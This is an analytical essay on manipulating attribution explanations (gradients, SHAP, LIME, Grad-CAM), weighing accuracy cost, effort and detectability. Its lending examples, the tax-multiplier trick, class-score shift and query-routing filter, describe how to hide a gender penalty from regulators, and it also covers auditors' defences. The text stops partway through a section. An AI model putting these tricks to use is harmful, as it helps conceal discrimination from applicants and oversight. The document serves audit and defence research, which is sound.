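# What it costs to manipulate gradient and attribution explanations: accuracy, effort and the risk of detection

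## Attribution explanations and the ways to falsify them

An attribution explanation is a list of scores, one for each input to a machine-learning model, showing how much each input contributed to a prediction. For a photograph, the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map, over the pixels. Developers use these explanations to find out why a model makes mistakes, clinicians can use them to check that a diagnosis rests on medical evidence, and banks can use them to draft the reasons they must give rejected loan applicants. These uses assume that the scores describe the model that made the prediction. This assumption can fail because the method is crude or because someone has falsified the result.

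If a regulator asks a lender to explain a credit model that penalizes women, an accurate attribution would rank gender among the most influential features and expose the lender to a charge of illegal discrimination. The lender therefore has a motive to present an explanation that attributes the model's decisions entirely to income and debt.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a denial to each applicant they turn down. In its official interpretation of the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* requires that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, though it has some freedom in how it identifies them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) warn in *Navigating Disagreement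 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a lender that misdescribes its model could give an innocuous reason for a denial that was based on a protected characteristic.

Recent changes in the law make such evidence more important. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Under that test a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed one group more without a business justification, whatever the policy's inputs. The change took effect on July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*), and two organisations sued to undo it in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The duty to give reasons remains, as does the ban on treating applicants differently because of their sex. A case under Regulation B now depends more on showing that the lender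 used gender, and an explanation of the model is one of the few places where an outsider can look for evidence of that. Bank supervisors have little leverage, because the Federal Reserve's *supervisory guidance on model risk management*, revised with two other agencies, sets no enforceable standards.

### How the methods reach their scores

A toy version of the lender's model makes the methods easy to compare:

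score = 3 × income − 2 × debt − 4 × gender

Income and debt range from 0 to 5, and gender is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. A woman with income 2 and debt 2 scores 6 − 4 − 4 = −2, so the lender rejects her. A man with the same finances scores +2 and gets the loan.

The plain gradient measures how fast the score changes as each input changes slightly. In a linear model it equals the weights, here 3, −2 and −4. In a neural network the gradient depends on the input values, and it can be close to zero for an input that matters a great deal if the score is flat around those values.

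Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the applicant's own value, which gives 6, −4 and −4. These add up to her score of −2. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the attributions add up to the score only for linear models. The method also depends on how the lender codes its data. If the lender records "man" as 1 and "woman" as 0, changes the gender weight to +4 and subtracts a constant 4, every applicant gets the same score as before. But the woman's gender input is now 0, so her gender attribution is also 0.

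Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the applicant *x* with a reference input *x′*. It averages the gradient along the straight line from one to the other and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

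The reference is an approved man with income 3 and debt 1, who scores 7. Relative to him, the rejected woman's attributions are −3 for income, −2 for debt and −4 for gender. They sum to −9, the whole difference between her score and his.

SHAP divides up the same difference with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Starting from the reference, it switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, records how much each switch moves the score, and averages over every possible order of switching. With *d* inputs, and *v*(*S*) standing for the model's output when only the inputs in the set *S* take the applicant's values, the attribution of input *i* is

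$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The toy model's three inputs can be switched in six orders. Because the model is linear, switching gender lowers the score by 4 points in every order, and SHAP gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients. Calculating SHAP values exactly becomes impractical beyond about twenty inputs, so common versions sample combinations of inputs instead.

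LIME also queries the model on altered copies of the input. It then fits a linear model, usually one with few terms, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If the replacement values come from the same approved man, an unrestricted fit recovers −3, −2 and −4. A fit limited to two terms would drop debt. LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP need only the model's outputs, whereas the gradient methods need to differentiate the model.

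Grad-CAM makes heatmaps for image classifiers using gradients at the last convolutional layer, where each "feature map" records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Suppose a class score adds up two feature maps with weights 3 and −2. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map, which recovers the weights, then uses them to sum the maps at each position. Where the maps have values 2 and 1, the heatmap value is 6 − 2 = 4. Where they have values 1 and 3, the sum is 3 − 6 = −3. Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero, so the heatmap doesn't show that this region counted against the class.

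For the rejected woman, the scores come out as follows.

| Method and reference | Income | Debt | Gender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | −2 | −4 | no meaning |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP, approved man | −3 | −2 | −4 | −9 |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP, approved woman | −3 | −2 | 0 | −5 |

In the last row the reference is a woman with income 3 and debt 1, who scores 3. Both applicants are women, so gender's attribution is zero. This correctly explains why the lender rejected one woman and approved the other, but it doesn't show whether the lender penalises women. The CFPB's two examples of acceptable methods compare the applicant with an average, either over people at or just above the passing score or over all applicants. With the average over all applicants, half of whom are women, gender's attribution would be −2.

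### Poor explanations and manipulated ones

Manipulation here means a deliberate change to a model, an input or a reported explanation that makes the explanation misleading. The natural comparison is with what the same method, with settings fixed in advance for good reasons, would produce on the unaltered model and data. A lender that chose a woman as the reference to make gender disappear from the explanation has manipulated it, whereas one that chose her without much thought has produced a poor explanation with identical numbers.

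Explanations vary a good deal even when nobody has manipulated them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction after small perturbations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey also give an example in which explanations differ although nobody has made a mistake. For a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly if the reference is (0, 0) but gives it all to the second input if the reference is (1, 0).

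Shanklin and colleagues show a similar difficulty in lending, using a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in rejection notices. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 points to each factor in the combination, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would have removed all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason, so the applicant may focus on the wrong problem even though the lender has hidden nothing.

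Tests of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour, do not settle such cases either. Shanklin and colleagues show that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. All this ordinary variation helps a manipulator, because an auditor who finds a suspicious explanation has to rule out chance and defensible choices before alleging deceit, and a lender who gets caught can blame either one.

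### What a manipulator can change

The lender's most direct option is to change the model. It can train a neural network further with an added objective that shifts the gradients towards harmless inputs while keeping the predictions nearly the same. This is possible because a model's predictions do not determine its explanations. The lender needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and code. It has that access, as does any contractor that trains models for it.

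The lender can also keep the biased model and put a filter in front of it. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of applications, many of which look unlike any real application. The filter sends those copies to an innocuous model and real applications to the biased one. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit this attack to Slack and colleagues. The attack works with any type of model and needs no gradients, but it requires control of the system that answers the auditor's queries.

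Other attacks leave the model alone and change its input. A perturbation too faint to notice can completely change the saliency map without changing the classifier's answer. Anyone who can submit or edit an image is a potential attacker. The usual technique needs the model's gradients, but Baniecki and Biecek also list versions that need only black-box access, in which the attacker sees only the model's answers. An outsider has little reason to manipulate an explanation to protect a lender, but the lender controls another input to the explanation, the sample of past applicants that SHAP uses as its reference. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack by Laberge and colleagues that biases this sample while keeping it statistically close to the full data.

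The lender can also leave the model and data untouched and falsify only the report. It might present a simple, readable substitute model as an explanation of how the complex deployed model works. This is called fairwashing if the substitute looks fair and the deployed model is not. Or the lender might try several methods and references and report the result that makes it look best. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) analyses this practice for counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision. Its definition of an "explanation specification" covers the model, the data, the generation method and the rule for ranking candidates, and a provider can exploit discretion over any of these. Falsifying a report requires only authority over what the regulator receives, not special access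 to the model.

Any lender with a compliance department can change an explanation without altering the data or the model, but this route had received the least attention when Baniecki and Biecek tabulated 23 attacks on explanations by what they alter. Of these, 13 change only data, six only the model, three both, and one only the explanation. The categories are a little imprecise. The table counts an attack by Merrer and Trédan as a change of model, although it involves a company giving customers explanations of a fair-looking substitute, which is closer to a false report. Even if that attack were reclassified, attacks that change only the explanation would remain the smallest group.

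### What manipulation costs

The accuracy cost is the predictive accuracy a model loses through manipulation. A lender would make more bad loans and lose customers as a result, but only if the manipulation changes the model that makes the decisions. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a substitute model gives the same answer as the model it is supposed to explain. People often confuse fidelity with the accuracy cost, and the toy lender shows how much they can differ.

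Suppose the lender tests its model on 100 people whose repayment outcomes it knows, half of them women, and the model is right about 80. It then shows the regulator a substitute without the gender term, which approves anyone for whom 3 × income − 2 × debt is at least 0. The two rules disagree only about women who score at least 0 but less than 4 on this formula, because the original model's gender penalty takes them below 0. If there are ten such women, the substitute matches the model on 90 of the 100 people, so its fidelity is 90%. The lender's accuracy stays at 80% because the original model still makes every decision.

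The substitute may even predict better than the deployed model. If seven of those ten women repaid, it is right about 84 people and the deployed model about 80, but it is still a false description of how the lender decides. The overall fidelity figure also hides that fidelity is 100% for the men and 80% for the women. All ten errors in the description concern women whom the deployed model rejected because of their gender.

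Effort covers the engineering time, computing, data and access a manipulation needs, and the work of keeping it secret from colleagues and auditors. Trying a different reference takes minutes, whereas a filter that must recognise an auditor's queries every time needs continual maintenance, and more people are likely to know about it.

Detectability is the probability that a given test, with given access, flags a manipulated explanation. It means little without the test's false-alarm rate. Suppose ten of 1,000 audited explanations are manipulated, and a test catches 90% of the manipulated ones but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag nine manipulated explanations and about 50 honest ones, so more than four in five flags will be false alarms.

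A manipulator can trade accuracy, effort and the risk of detection against one another. The false report leaves the lender's accuracy intact, but each rejected applicant whom the substitute model would have approved is evidence against the report. Retraining can make the explanation come from the model in use, which removes that kind of mismatch but may make the lending decisions worse. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, regard fairwashing as a structural risk of every explanation computed after the fact, which suggests they have little faith in these drawbacks as a safeguard. Whether they are right depends on whether the drawbacks are large enough to stop a lender from falsifying its explanations, or leave enough of a trace to expose one that does.

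## Why a model's predictions do not fix its explanations

A lender can sometimes change an explanation without changing a single decision, so that the accuracy cost is exactly zero. The toy lender's model subtracts 4 × gender from the score, and gender is always 0 or 1. Suppose the lender rewrites that term:

score = 3 × income − 2 × debt − 4 × (3 × gender² − 2 × gender³)

The expression in brackets is still 0 for a man and 1 for a woman, so every applicant keeps the same score. But its slope, 6 × gender − 6 × gender², is zero at both values. The plain gradient for the rejected woman therefore changes from 3, −2 and −4 to 3, −2 and 0. The score now falls with gender only at values between 0 and 1, which no application contains.

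This trick is easy to defeat. Integrated Gradients, with the approved man as its reference, adds up the slope from 0 to 1 and still attributes −4 to gender. An auditor could also change the gender on one application and see the score fall by 4 points. The trick works because predictions on real data fix the model's output only at inputs that occur, while a gradient also depends on the output at neighbouring inputs, some of which never occur.

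### The theorem and its premises

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Their main premise is that real data lie on a smooth surface, the data manifold, whose number of dimensions, *d*, is far smaller than the number of inputs, *D*. A 28 × 28 pixel picture of a shoe has 784 inputs, but very few of the possible changes to those pixels produce another plausible picture of a shoe.

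At any real input, *d* independent directions run along the surface and the other *D* − *d* lead off it. Training and testing use only real inputs, so they constrain the model's slope only along the surface. Anders and colleagues show that any smooth function on the surface extends to the whole input space with any chosen slopes in the other directions. Near each point they add a term that is zero on the surface and grows with distance from it at the chosen rate, then blend these local pieces smoothly. The resulting model gives the same output as the original everywhere on the surface, so it has the same training, validation and test error.

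The proof also assumes that the original model's slopes are bounded. This allows a rescaling that puts every attribution between −0.5 and 0.5 and leaves their relative sizes alone. Now take any target explanation *h*ᵗ. The second model's explanation *h* matches it exactly in the *D* − *d* directions off the surface. In each of the *d* directions along the surface the two can differ by at most 1. The mean-squared error is therefore

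$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(h_i-h^t_i\bigr)^2\;\le\;\frac{d}{D}$$

For FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, Anders and colleagues used 30 dimensions to estimate the surface. This gives a bound of 30/784, or about 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 on a scale one unit wide. The proof covers the plain gradient, gradient times input and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs layer by layer.

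The bound is useless for the toy lender. Income and debt vary freely and gender takes two values, so the data lie on two planes in a three-dimensional space, and *d*/*D* is 2/3. The lender could still hide the gender penalty because it only had to change one attribution, which the data did not determine. It could not have hidden the effect of income this way, because applicants with the same debt and gender have many different incomes, and their scores determine the slope. A low bound is therefore a poor guide to whether a fairwasher can succeed on tabular data, which depends more on which inputs' attributions the data determine.

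### The price on real images

The theorem proves that a suitable model exists, but nobody has a formula for the surface on which photographs lie. Anders and colleagues therefore approximated the second model by training the original further. One training objective kept its outputs close to the old ones, and another pushed its explanations towards a heatmap shaped like the number 42. They did this for handwritten digits (MNIST), FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

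The manipulated explanations were close to the target on both training and test images, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. One manipulated model could produce misleading explanations under the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at once. Anders and colleagues summarise the change in accuracy as about 0.2 percent, but their detailed results, which cover four explanation methods, show that it depended on the data.

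| Data | Original accuracy | Accuracy after manipulation | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.01–0.13 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.04–0.24 |
| CIFAR10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.39–0.94 |

The largest loss of accuracy on CIFAR10 raises the number of mistakes from 753 to 847 in 10,000 images, an increase of an eighth. That is small, but a developer comparing two versions of the model would probably notice it. An exact construction would lose no accuracy, so the loss reflects how imperfectly the training procedure separated directions off the surface from directions along it. These are small networks from 2020, and the accuracy lost through fine-tuning on the far larger ImageNet collection has to be measured separately.

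### A redundant tax feature and its hidden cost

Anders and colleagues also give a lending example that needs no neural network. A bank computes a raw score of 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and income runs from 0 to 1. The logistic function turns the raw score into a probability of approval, so a raw score of 0 gives a probability of 0.50. The gradient of the raw score consists of the two weights, and gender accounts for 90% of their total.

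The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Under a flat tax of 40%, taxes always equal 0.4 × income, so the quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for everybody. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the raw score without affecting anyone:

raw score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

raw score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1000 × taxes

The gradient is now 0.9, 400.1 and −1000. Gender's share of the total absolute gradient has fallen from 90% to 0.06%, so the model appears to rely on applicants' finances.

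The two versions of the model agree only when the tax figure is exactly right. If an applicant's recorded taxes are 0.001 too low, the raw score rises by 1, and a probability of approval of 0.50 becomes 0.73. With a top income of $200,000 in the data, an error of 0.001 is $200. The raw scores of a man and a woman with the same income differ by 1.8 points, so recording the woman's taxes $360 too low would cancel the difference. The original model had no tax input, and an error of 0.001 in income moved its raw score by only 0.0001.

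The published experiment could not show this loss of accuracy. Anders and colleagues first used two real credit datasets, but the licences did not allow them to publish the results, so they generated artificial applicants and calculated the taxes from the incomes. Actual taxpayers have deductions, refunds and several tax rates, so a bank that used a multiplier of 1,000 on their records would lend more or less at random.

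But a bank doesn't need such a large multiplier. The table shows the effects of smaller ones. The last column gives the new probability for an applicant who started at 0.50 and whose taxes are recorded 0.001 too low.

| Multiplier | Gradient for gender, income, taxes | Gender's share | Probability after the tax error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 90% | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.9, 1.3, −3 | 17% | 0.501 |
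| 10 | 0.9, 4.1, −10 | 6% | 0.502 |
| 100 | 0.9, 40.1, −100 | 0.6% | 0.525 |
| 1,000 | 0.9, 400.1, −1000 | 0.06% | 0.731 |

With a multiplier of 3, gender ranks last of the three inputs. With a multiplier of 10, the prediction for an applicant whose deductions put the tax figure 0.02 below the rule would rise from 0.50 to 0.55, which might cost the bank a little money. The bank can limit this hidden cost by choosing a smaller multiplier, and a small one is enough if it only wants gender to drop down the ranking.

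The manipulation can also be detected in the explanation itself. For an applicant with an income of 0.5, gradient times input assigns 200.05 to income and −200 to taxes. An auditor who knows that these two inputs move together can add their attributions. The sum is 0.05, against 0.9 for gender, which makes the discrimination visible again. This check takes almost no effort when the auditor already knows how the inputs are linked, but with hundreds of partly related features, or with pixels, finding such links takes most of the effort.

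### A false explanation, or a true one about impossible applicants

The bank could argue that it has not falsified anything, because the gradient was calculated correctly and the model's output really would change sharply if an applicant's taxes changed while income stayed the same. On this view, the explanation correctly answers an unusual question. The regulator would reply that it asked why the bank approves some of its actual applicants and rejects others, and among those applicants taxes never change without income changing too.

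Which of them is right depends partly on how accurate the records are. If the tax figures contain errors, the bank approves and rejects people because of those errors. The large tax attribution is then partly accurate, and the bank loses money on bad loans. If the figures are exact, the bank loses nothing, and the attribution describes behaviour that never affects an applicant. The manipulation therefore costs the bank least when it is most misleading, which is a reason to call it manipulation even if the attribution is computed correctly.

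A better argument for the bank is that models nobody has manipulated have a milder form of the same problem. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of an attribution's length lies along the data manifold. In one test they generated digits on a known 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixels, where a random attribution would have about √(10/1024), or 0.1, of its length along the surface. On all six datasets, the gradients of ordinarily trained classifiers had a larger fraction along the manifold than random attributions did, but a smaller one than Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

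The two parts of an attribution also looked different. For a picture of a 3, the part along the surface gave negative scores where extra strokes would make it an 8, while the part off the surface was a scatter of unrelated spots. Participants in a user study, who did not know what the images were, picked the parts along the surface as more structured. Bordt and colleagues also show that a network can generalise well even when its gradients are poorly aligned with the surface.

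A manipulator who changes the gradient off the surface is therefore often overwriting noise rather than a sound explanation. An auditor cannot infer deceit from a large off-manifold component alone, because honest training produces one too. This does not excuse the bank in the credit example, because the original gradient there was clear.

### Projecting the explanation onto the data

If a manipulator can alter the gradient only in directions that leave the data surface, an auditor can discard that part of the gradient. The auditor estimates which directions run along the surface at a given input and keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in them. Anders and colleagues call the result a tangent-space-projected explanation. Two models with identical outputs on the surface have identical slopes along it, so their projected gradients are also identical.

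In the credit example, the forbidden direction is (0, 0.4, −1), because any step along it breaks the tax rule. Removing the component along this direction from the original gradient (0.9, 0.1, 0) leaves roughly (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Doing the same to the manipulated gradient (0.9, 400.1, −1000) leaves the same vector, which brings gender's share back to 88%.

For images, the auditor has to estimate the surface from data. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional patch through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed on CIFAR10, where even an image's nearest neighbours are quite different from it. There they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, for each of the ten classes and derived the directions from it. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR10's tiny images, and they describe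 doing the same for ImageNet as expensive and challenging. An auditor has to do this work whether or not the company is honest, and also needs the training data and white-box access.

The defence held up fairly well when its designers attacked it directly. They trained new models specifically to distort the projected explanations on FashionMNIST, first with the same settings as before and then with more than twice the weight on the explanation. Both times, the projected heatmaps moved much less towards the target than ordinary ones had. This matches the theory, since changing a slope along the surface means changing predictions on real data. But the defence protects the auditor only to the extent that the estimate of the surface is accurate, and its designers ran these tests themselves.

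On tabular data, the nearest-neighbour version could itself remove the attribution that a fairwasher wants to hide. In the credit example, a man and a woman are always at least 2 units apart because gender is coded as 1 and −1, while two women are never more than about 1.1 apart. A woman's nearest neighbours are therefore all women. A patch fitted through them contains no gender direction, so the projection would delete the gender attribution from an unmanipulated explanation. An auditor has to decide to treat gender as a permitted direction, as in the calculation above.

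### Adding the same amount to every class score

Projection also fails against a manipulation that exploits how classifiers turn scores into probabilities. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) point out that the probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, whereas methods such as Grad-CAM usually explain a single class's score.

Suppose the toy lender's model has one score for approval, 3 × income − 2 × debt − 4 × gender, and another for rejection, which is always 0. The lender adds 4 × gender to both. The approval score becomes 3 × income − 2 × debt and the rejection score becomes 4 × gender, but the difference between them does not change. An explanation of the approval score no longer includes gender.

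Unlike the tax trick, this one leaves the model's probabilities unchanged for every possible input, including wrongly recorded ones. Projecting the gradient doesn't help either, because the two models' approval scores differ even for real applicants. But an auditor can recover the −4 with almost no extra work by explaining the difference between the approval and rejection scores. DiffGradCAM applies this idea to heatmaps. According to Piland and colleagues, it gives the same maps as Grad-CAM for models that haven't been manipulated, and it isn't fooled by models trained for this kind of manipulation.

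### Changing the input instead of the model

Someone who cannot change the model may still be able to change its inputs. Suppose a model outputs the larger of an applicant's two debts. With debts of 1.01 and 1.00, the output is 1.01 and the gradient attributes it entirely to the first debt. If the debts change to 1.00 and 1.01, the output is still 1.01, but the gradient attributes it entirely to the second. The gradients of most image classifiers also change abruptly at many inputs, because these classifiers consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the output of such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the borders.

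Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, worked out how far an explanation can move in this way. All inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient stands at right angles to it, as a flagpole does to the ground. Moving along the surface keeps the output constant, and the flagpole tilts as fast as the ground curves. For two nearby inputs *p* and *p*₀ on the surface,

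$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here *h* is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, and *d*_g is the distance between the inputs measured along the surface. *C* depends on the network's weights, and β describes how sharply the network's units bend. The bound applies to softplus units, a rounded version of ReLU that gets closer to ReLU as β grows. For a true ReLU network, the right-hand side becomes infinite. Distance matters as well as curvature, because two images that look the same can be far apart along a crumpled surface. An attacker may therefore be able to change the explanation more than the tiny change in pixels would suggest.

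They also ran attacks, because an upper limit doesn't prove that anyone can reach it. For each of six explanation methods, they took 100 ImageNet photographs and altered each one, almost invisibly, until its heatmap resembled that of another photograph. For instance, a picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat. The classifier's answer stayed the same for every image, and its output typically changed by around 0.001.

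The attack does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged, but it takes more effort. Each alteration works for only one image and took 500 to 1,500 rounds of optimisation on the main network, and up to 4,000 on another. A company that expected an audit of 10,000 files would have to repeat this 10,000 times, whereas retraining the model can make its explanations misleading even on files it has never seen. An auditor who obtains the original file from the patient or applicant can also compare it with the altered one. Invisible alterations are a much bigger problem for images and sound than for loan applications, where changing a gender field from 1 to 0.999 would attract attention.

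### How far smoothing helps

The factor β in the bound suggests a defence. An auditor can leave the deployed model unchanged and calculate the explanation on a copy that uses softplus units with a β of about 1 instead of ReLUs. In the two-debt example, the smoothed gradient gives the larger debt 1/(1 + e^(−0.01)) of the credit, or about 50.2%, and the smaller one 49.8%. Swapping the debts changes each one's share by about half a percentage point instead of reversing the explanation.

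Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images. When they attacked the smoothed explanations directly, the explanations still changed somewhat but ended up much further from the targets than unsmoothed ones had. The method takes one pass through the network and back, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. Its main drawback is that it explains a smoothed version of the model. The deployed model in the example responds only to the larger debt, so an explanation that splits the credit evenly is stable but inaccurate. Smoothing also doesn't prevent the tax trick, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere and averaging cannot change it.

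### Newer attacks on ImageNet classifiers and CLIP

The 2019 attacks needed the model's gradients and many steps. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) describe an attack that needs access only to the model's predictions and explanations. It blends faint features from a picture of the runner-up class into the image in a single step. They measured the total change in the heatmap as a percentage of the original, which can exceed 100%, and compared it with the change caused by random noise.

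On a ViT-B16, a transformer-based classifier, a typical attack setting changed the explanation by 109%, while noise changed it by 56%. On ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, the same setting changed it by 53% and noise by 50%. With the smallest number of altered pixels, noise changed the ResNet explanation more than the attack did. The classifier's confidence usually shifted by less than 5 percentage points. The ResNet result reflects how unstable the explanations already were more than the strength of the attack, so an auditor could not easily tell a manipulated image from a bad scan. The attacker can spoil an explanation this way but can't choose what it will show.

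In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its heatmaps show how similar each patch of an image is to a given phrase. Their alterations push the heatmap towards a chosen irrelevant target, such as the ground in a picture of a bench. No predicted probability moved by more than 0.004 on average in any of their main tests.

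The attack changed the heatmaps less than the paper's title implies. Overlap between the most important patches before and after the attack was measured as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. On ImageNet it fell to between 0.45 and 0.55, which means that 62% to 71% of the top patches remained in the top set. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87, so at least 84% remained. Alterations made for one version of CLIP carried over only partly to others, with overlaps of 0.59 to 0.86.

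It is also unclear how much of the shift came from the component of the attack designed to cause it. Babadi and Karimipour tested the components separately, but they attribute the same result to one variant in the text and another in the table. If the table is right, the heatmap changed most under the variant without the component that targets it.

Audio models have the same weakness. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) reports attacks on detectors of faked audio that distorted the explanations while preserving the classifications and the measured sound quality. Vulnerability again varied considerably between architectures, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

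### The price of stable explanations

Auditors can smooth an explanation after training, but developers can also train the model to have less curvature. In a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) derived a simpler bound that also covers small changes in the output. Under this bound, the explanation can change by at most the maximum size of the network's second derivatives times the length of the path between the two inputs. They reduced the second derivatives by keeping the weights small, using softplus units and penalising curvature during training.

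They tested the result on CIFAR10 with random noise too weak to affect most predictions. This is a gentler test than an attack that searches for the worst alteration. In an ordinary network, the correlation between the gradient maps before and after the noise was only 0.32. All three measures together raised it to 0.73. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP, which was already stable. Moderate settings reduced accuracy only slightly, and keeping the weights small raised it, but strong settings reduced it more.

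In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested their defence against real attacks, and noted that earlier attackers had succeeded against softplus networks. They trained models on extra examples placed to keep the gradient pointing in the same direction around each image. Under the strongest untargeted attack on FashionMNIST, the rank correlation between the explanations before and after the attack was 0.69, compared with 0.54 for softplus units alone. Strengthening the defence reduced accuracy from 88.4% to 87.0% on FashionMNIST but did not change it on MNIST.

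More recent results show a much larger loss of accuracy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberately altered images, with a filter that blurs its internal feature maps. The saliency maps became sparser and withstood noise better, and 65 graduate students rated them as more informative. But accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR10, and from 96.3% to 66.6% on ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. Adversarial training also made the gradient maps less stable than ordinary training did, as measured by how much the explanation changes relative to the model's raw output. The filter only partly corrected this.

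The attack by Anders and colleagues falsified the explanations of a CIFAR10 classifier while lowering its accuracy by at most 0.94 points, whereas stabilising explanations through adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and adversarial training also protects predictions, raising accuracy on attacked CIFAR10 images from 4.8% to 53.9%. Even so, few companies would give up 10 points of accuracy for better heatmaps unless someone required it, and a company that wants to mislead has no reason to train for stability.

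An auditor with access to the model can instead ask for a guarantee about a particular explanation. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times and record how often each pixel ranks among the most important. If a pixel falls on the same side of the line in more than a share τ of the noisy copies, they certify it, and otherwise they abstain. No alteration of the image smaller than

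$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

can change a certified pixel's status in the smoothed map, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because they estimate the shares by sampling, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence and not with certainty. They applied it to 12 explanation methods and five ImageNet classifiers, and found the best balance of stability and accuracy in LRP and RISE, which masks random parts of the image and watches the output.

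The guaranteed radius can be small. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, *R* is 0.17 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of that size alters each value by about a tenth of one brightness step out of 255. An attacker who alters every pixel by one full step exceeds the radius. The certificate also covers only changes to the image. If a company has retrained its model to produce the same misleading heatmap on every noisy copy, Anani and colleagues' procedure will certify that heatmap as stable.

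## How much accuracy is lost when a model is fine-tuned to mislead

Retraining a model to mislead can in theory leave every prediction unchanged, but in practice it costs some accuracy. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, measured this cost on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They took three networks that already classified the photographs well (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further, to minimise

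$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_C+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct category a high probability. The second is a penalty on the explanation, which is small when the heatmap looks the way the manipulator wants. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the classification loss. With λ = 2, a change that raises the classification loss by 0.1 still lowers the total loss if it reduces the penalty by more than 0.05.

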